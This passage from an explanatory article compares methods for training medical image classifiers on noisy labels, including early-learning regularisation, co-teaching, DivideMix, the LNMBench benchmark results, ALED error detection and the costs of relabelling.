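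### Early stopping and regularisation

Networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise wrong labels, so a developer can stop training when accuracy on held-out noisy labels peaks. The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate or the transition matrix.

Early-learning regularisation lets training continue but holds the network to its earlier answers. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each example and adds a term to the penalty that discourages departures from it, as *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) explains. The term is

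λ × ln(1 − agreement),

where λ sets its strength. The agreement is the current probability of each class times its average past probability, added up over the classes.

Suppose the network has so far given a patient a 90% probability of illness, but the label says "healthy". If the network now switches to a 90% probability of "healthy", cross-entropy falls by 2.2. Its agreement with its past predictions also falls, from 0.82 to 0.18, which raises the extra term by 1.5λ. With λ = 2, the switch raises the total loss, so the network keeps its original answer. Using averages of past predictions as the training labels isn't enough, since Liu and colleagues found that these averages eventually fit the wrong labels too.

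The method also preserves early mistakes. If a network at first classifies every patient with a rare form of a disease as healthy, the extra term makes that error harder to correct. Early predictions are also unreliable when the wrong labels follow a simple pattern, as they do under BadLabel.

### Small-loss selection

If a network learns correct labels first, the labels it fits worst are the most likely to be wrong. Co-teaching uses this to choose examples for two networks that it trains at the same time. In each batch, each network passes the examples with the lowest loss to the other, which learns only from those. The share passed on is 1 − η, where η is the flip rate, so at a flip rate of 20% each network passes on about 102 of every 128 examples. The exchange reduces the risk that a network will keep reinforcing its own mistakes. The method's original paper, *Co-teaching* (2018), gives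 no theory of how well the resulting networks perform on new data.

DivideMix does not require the flip rate as an input. It fits two bell curves to the losses of all the training examples, one for the low losses and one for the high, and treats the examples in the low group as correctly labelled. It replaces the labels of the other examples with the network's own predictions and trains on those images too.

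Both methods can discard the patients a hospital most needs the model to recognise. A correct label also has a high loss if the patient is unusual or the network has seen few similar cases. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a rare form of a disease. If a method drops the 10% of labels with the highest loss before the network has learned the rare form, most of those 200 patients may be among the 1,000 dropped. The network then cannot learn from them, so their loss stays high and the method drops them again in the next round.

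### LNMBench: ten methods on seven medical datasets

In LNMBench, a benchmark published in December 2025, Ma and colleagues compared ten robust training methods with ordinary cross-entropy training on medical images. They used the same network design throughout and ran each test three times.

The methods fall into four groups:

- T-Revision and VolMinNet estimate the transition matrix without requiring perfect examples.
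- SCE adds a bounded penalty to cross-entropy, and CDR restrains the parameters that seem to be fitting noise.
- Co-teaching and three relatives, Co-teaching+, JoCoR and CoDis, select examples with low loss.
- DivideMix and DISC also select examples, but give the rest new labels.

The researchers treated the labels in four of the datasets as correct, then added errors to them. PathMNIST has images of nine kinds of colon tissue in roughly equal numbers. In DermaMNIST (skin lesions), BloodMNIST (blood cells) and OrganCMNIST (organs on CT scans), some classes are much rarer than others. The other three datasets have real errors. For DRTiD, community health workers graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, and experts later agreed on the correct grades. Kaggle DR+ is a larger collection of retinal photographs. For CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, software produced the training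 labels by reading reports, and radiologists labeled the test images.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training, then each method's gain or loss in percentage points. The results come from the epoch with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels, a selection method a hospital could also use.

| Method | PathMNIST, 50% symmetric | PathMNIST, 20% feature-dependent | PathMNIST, 50% feature-dependent | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
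|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 93.4% | 76.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 34.3% |
| T-Revision | −5.8 | −1.9 | −12.9 | −5.7 | −9.0 | +1.5 |
| VolMinNet | −0.2 | −2.6 | −4.2 | −11.6 | −9.8 | +5.1 |
| SCE | +1.3 | +1.7 | +14.0 | −4.3 | −1.7 | +3.9 |
| CDR | +2.0 | +1.4 | +5.3 | −6.8 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Co-teaching | −5.3 | −3.1 | +13.3 | −22.5 | −4.4 | +1.5 |
| Co-teaching+ | −0.7 | −1.2 | +4.9 | −14.2 | −13.9 | −7.0 |
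| CoDis | −4.7 | +0.1 | +11.4 | −16.8 | −16.1 | +1.6 |
| JoCoR | −3.0 | −3.3 | −5.3 | −15.1 | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| DISC | −2.6 | −5.2 | +7.8 | −15.1 | −13.3 | −0.7 |
| DivideMix | −2.8 | −0.5 | +12.0 | −6.6 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

With 20% feature-dependent noise, seven of the ten methods did worse than ordinary training, and the best gained less than two points. Several methods gained more than ten points, but only at 50% noise. The pattern was similar on BloodMNIST and OrganCMNIST, where the best gains were 3 to 4 points at 20% and 14 to 15 points at 50%. An error rate of 50% is far higher than the rate in the Dublin diabetes records or the colon slides. The researchers also supplied Co-teaching and its relatives with the true flip rate, which a hospital would not have.

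Every method collapsed at 90% noise. For symmetric noise, this is weak evidence about the methods. The benchmark's formula makes 90% of the labels wrong, and with nine classes the correct label is no longer the most common one once more than 89% are wrong.

The robust methods look better in Ma and colleagues' own ranking, which uses average accuracy over the last five epochs. By then, ordinary training had memorised many wrong labels. Co-teaching and DISC rank first overall, Co-teaching+ and DivideMix lead for symmetric noise, Co-teaching and CoDis for feature-dependent noise, and SCE and CDR for real errors. With 50% symmetric noise, ordinary training reached 93% accuracy at the epoch chosen using noisy labels but only 52% at the end. With 20% feature-dependent noise, eight methods beat ordinary training at the end, compared with three at the chosen epoch. Much of the methods' apparent benefit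 therefore comes from avoiding late memorisation, which a developer can also do by stopping training early.

### What happened to the rare classes

Class imbalance hurt the selection methods most. On DermaMNIST with 20% feature-dependent noise, Co-teaching was 6.6 points less accurate than ordinary training. It kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. Many of these discarded images had a higher loss than most of the mislabelled ones.

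Overall accuracy can hide such failures. About 67% of the lesions in DermaMNIST are ordinary moles, so a model that always predicted "mole" would be about 67% accurate. With 50% noise, the best method reached 69% accuracy and ordinary training reached 67%, so these scores don't show that any of the models could recognise the other lesions.

To test the effect of imbalance, Ma and colleagues removed images from PathMNIST until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20% feature-dependent noise, Co-teaching and DISC still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training, but they did worse on the rare classes. On the balanced version, they beat ordinary training on every class. CDR, which discards no examples, did so in both versions.

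The results for real label errors are the most worrying. On DRTiD, no method beat ordinary training when noisy labels were used to choose the epoch. Co-teaching recognised the three mildest grades of retinopathy about as well as ordinary training did, but it failed completely on the two most severe grades, where patients most urgently need treatment. DISC was accurate only for healthy eyes. At the final epoch, SCE, CDR, VolMinNet and Co-teaching+ all beat ordinary training, although Ma and colleagues write that only SCE did.

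They also tried to repair DivideMix and DISC by using different selection thresholds for common and rare classes, softening the labels early in training and adding SCE's bounded penalty. This raised DISC's accuracy from 44.3% to 58.2% on DRTiD, from 53.9% to 68.9% on Kaggle DR+ and from 33.6% to 41.2% on CheXpert. The repaired version beat ordinary training on Kaggle DR+ and CheXpert but not on DRTiD. It needs testing on other data, because the researchers developed it after seeing how the original methods failed on these datasets.

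The CheXpert results are especially uncertain. Most of the published accuracies are whole multiples of 1/137, which suggests that the test set had only about 137 images. In that case each accuracy has a standard error of about four points, so most of the differences in that column could be due to chance. The losses on DRTiD, which has 1,100 test images, are more reliable. The benchmark also left out methods designed for medical data because their code was not public.

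### Finding and removing suspect labels

Cleaning methods look for wrong labels before the final training run. Confident learning, the basis of the popular program Cleanlab, sets a threshold for each class from a model's own predictions. If patients labelled "ill" have an average predicted probability of illness of 70%, any patient labelled "healthy" with a prediction above 70% is flagged as possibly mislabelled. Other methods use a vote among several models. Islam, Kim and Dutta (2026), in *Mislabel Identification Using Transfer Learning-Based Ensemble Method*, trained five networks on part of the data and used them to check the rest. They flagged about 751 MNIST digits, but found on inspection that some were ambiguous or of poor quality rather than mislabelled.

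Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, argue that confident learning misses too many errors. Their method, ALED, looks at the features inside a network instead of its final predictions, because the last layer is more likely to have memorised wrong labels. For two classes it works as follows:

1. Train a network on the recorded labels and take each image's features from just before the last layer.
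2. Reduce them to two numbers: the image's position along the line between the two class averages, and its position along one random direction.
3. Fit a multidimensional bell curve to each class, using a method that ignores outliers.
4. Repeat with a new random direction, ten times in all, and average the results.
5. Flag a label as wrong if the image's features are more than twice as likely under the other class.

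The researchers randomly flipped 5% of the labels in four medical datasets and tested whether each method could find them. These are the results with DenseNet121, a network that had already learned from everyday photographs:

| Dataset | Errors found by confident learning | Flagged labels that were wrong | Errors found by ALED | Flagged labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays | 42% | 94% | 85% | 84% |
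| Blood cells | 29% | 100% | 91% | 96% |
| Retinal photographs | 14% | 26% | 47% | 32% |
| Breast ultrasound | 0% | 0% | 7% | 29% |

ALED found more errors on every dataset, but it did poorly on the breast scans, which had only 546 training images. It was also less precise with networks trained from scratch, where only 57% of the labels it flagged on the pneumonia X-rays were wrong, compared with 96% for confident learning.

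In a separate test, Chaudhry and colleagues flipped 10% of the pneumonia labels, removed the examples flagged as probably mislabeled and retrained the network. Over 50 runs, removing the examples ALED flagged reduced errors on a clean test set by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for standard confident learning. The original network already used early stopping, with the best epoch chosen on noisy validation labels, so removing the flagged examples helped beyond early stopping alone.

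All the errors in these tests were random flips between two classes, which are the easiest kind to find. If doctors consistently mislabel one type of scan, the network learns to assign those scans to the wrong class, and ALED is unlikely to flag them. Chaudhry and colleagues consider it worse to miss a wrong label than to remove a correct one, especially in large datasets with many similar examples. That is reasonable for common conditions, but a dataset may have too few examples of a rare condition to lose any that are correctly labelled.

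### Cleaning that did not help

In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) tested cleaning on real labels for 870,514 apps. The labels recorded whether each app later disappeared from Google's app store. The goal was to predict which apps break the store's rules, but developers also withdraw apps themselves, and some harmful apps stay in the store unnoticed. Medical records have the same weakness when a billing code stands in for a disease.

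The researchers removed suspect apps from the 609,359 used for training. The AUC without any cleaning was 0.791.

| Apps removed from the training data | Number | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | −0.001 |
| Unusual features for their label | 30,430 | −0.003 |
| Most similar apps have the opposite label | 162,690 | −0.006 |
| A simple model predicts the opposite label | 185,451 | −0.023 |
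| Flagged by any detector | 275,254 | −0.022 |

Removing the flagged apps did not improve the model, whichever detector was used. The researchers ran no significance tests, but with 261,155 test apps, the two largest drops in performance are too big to be chance. A shortage of training data can't explain them, because a model trained on a balanced sample of only 100,000 apps had an AUC of 0.794. The third detector flagged 30% of the training apps, and these probably included many difficult but correctly labelled cases that the model needed to learn from.

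The study shows only that cleaning did not improve agreement with the recorded labels. The test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a real improvement might not appear in the results.

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also trained a model only on apps that all three detectors had flagged. Its AUC was 0.25, so it mostly ranked apps in the wrong order, and the researchers interpret this as evidence of systematic label errors. But two of the detectors pick apps whose label contradicts a model's prediction or the labels of similar apps. In such a group, the features would tend to predict the opposite label even if every label were right. The researchers' check against malware scanners is better evidence. Among removed apps that two scanning tools had confirmed as suspicious, those flagged by all three detectors were less than half as common as expected.

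### Learning the error pattern from a small checked set

A model trained only on the recorded labels can't distinguish unusual patients from mislabelled ones. Tjandra and Wiens address this with an alignment set, a small group of patients for whom both the recorded and the true label are known, for example because doctors have reviewed their charts.

The method trains two networks. One predicts the disease, and the other uses a patient's recorded label and features to predict whether that label is correct. Both first learn from the alignment set, then take turns learning from the full dataset, where the second network's estimate determines how much each label counts. This is a form of reweighting. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes reweighting from loss correction because reweighting gives each example its own weight.

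Reweighting alone would reduce the influence of any group with many label errors. If 40% of women's labels and 20% of men's are wrong, women would keep 60% of their original weight and men 80%. Tjandra and Wiens therefore divide each group's weights by its estimated share of correct labels, which restores both groups to full weight.

Tjandra and Wiens tested the method on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, using artificial errors that depended on patients' features and were more common among non-white patients. Their main measure combined AUC with how similar the true and false positive rates were for white and non-white patients. For predicting acute respiratory failure, the method scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for the best alternative. All the methods had access to the correct labels in the alignment set, so the advantage came from how Tjandra and Wiens used those labels.

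The alignment set was 2% of the training data, or about 250 patients. Only about 11 of them would have developed respiratory failure, which is very few for learning which true cases the records omit. Performance fell noticeably when the alignment set was 3% or smaller, and on some datasets when one group made up almost all of the set. The label errors were also unlike most clinical ones, since real records more often omit true cases than include false ones. If flips were equally likely for patients with and without respiratory failure, roughly nine in ten positive labels would be false at the error rates used in several of the tests (20% for white patients and 40% for others).

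### Better features, robust methods or better labels

Ordinary training with a good stopping point should be the baseline that any robust method has to beat. Features learned from other data can improve ordinary training further. In Bernhardt and colleagues' photograph experiment, first training a network on unlabelled images raised accuracy about twice as much as re-labelling a third of the training images did. But good features are not always enough. The best pre-trained model on the Vietnamese chest X-rays lost the most accuracy when labels were wrong, and in another of Bernhardt's tests, co-teaching beat a pre-trained network when errors depended on the image.

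Among the robust methods in LNMBench, SCE and CDR are the safest to try. Both use every example, and neither lost more than seven points on any dataset in the table. Selection methods are better suited to balanced classes with a large share of wrong labels. Loss correction is a good choice when the error rates are known and depend mainly on the true class, as in the clinical experiments where it reversed almost all the harm from missed cases.

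The benefit of relabelling depends on which scans the experts reread. By the two-class formula, 10,000 scans with 5% random label errors are worth about 8,100 correctly labelled scans. If ALED worked as well as it did on the pneumonia X-rays, it would flag about 500 labels, of which about 420 would be wrong. Correcting those would make the dataset worth about 9,700 correctly labelled scans, a gain of 1,600. Rereading 500 scans at random would uncover only 25 errors and add the equivalent of about 90 correct labels, so the experts would do better to label 500 new scans. With ALED's results on the retinal photographs, about 730 readings would add the equivalent of roughly 870 correct labels, which is hardly better than labelling 730 new scans.

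These calculations apply to scattered errors. When errors are concentrated in one kind of patient, new records from the same source repeat the mistake, and correcting a few labels can help far more than the formula suggests. If doctors have labelled 120 of 200 patients with a rare form of a disease as healthy, correcting just 21 of those labels would make most of the 200 labels correct. A detector is unlikely to find these patients, because the model has learned the same mistake. Doctors would have to look for them, for example by reviewing a random sample of charts from each group in which they suspect underdiagnosis.

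Checking a random sample is therefore a poor way to clean a dataset but a good way to measure its errors. If 10% of labels are wrong, checking 300 randomly chosen charts will estimate the error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. The same charts can provide rough values for the transition matrix and, if the developer keeps them out of training, form the start of a clean test set. For a rare disease, experts should also review every chart labeled positive, because there are few of them and a large share may be wrong.

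When a detector flags a label, an expert should check it before anyone deletes the example. In the app-store study, deleting flagged examples in bulk made the model worse, and on the skin lesions, Co-teaching's automatic selection left two rare classes with no correctly labelled examples. An expert can keep the flagged labels that are right and fix the others, so every patient stays in the training data.
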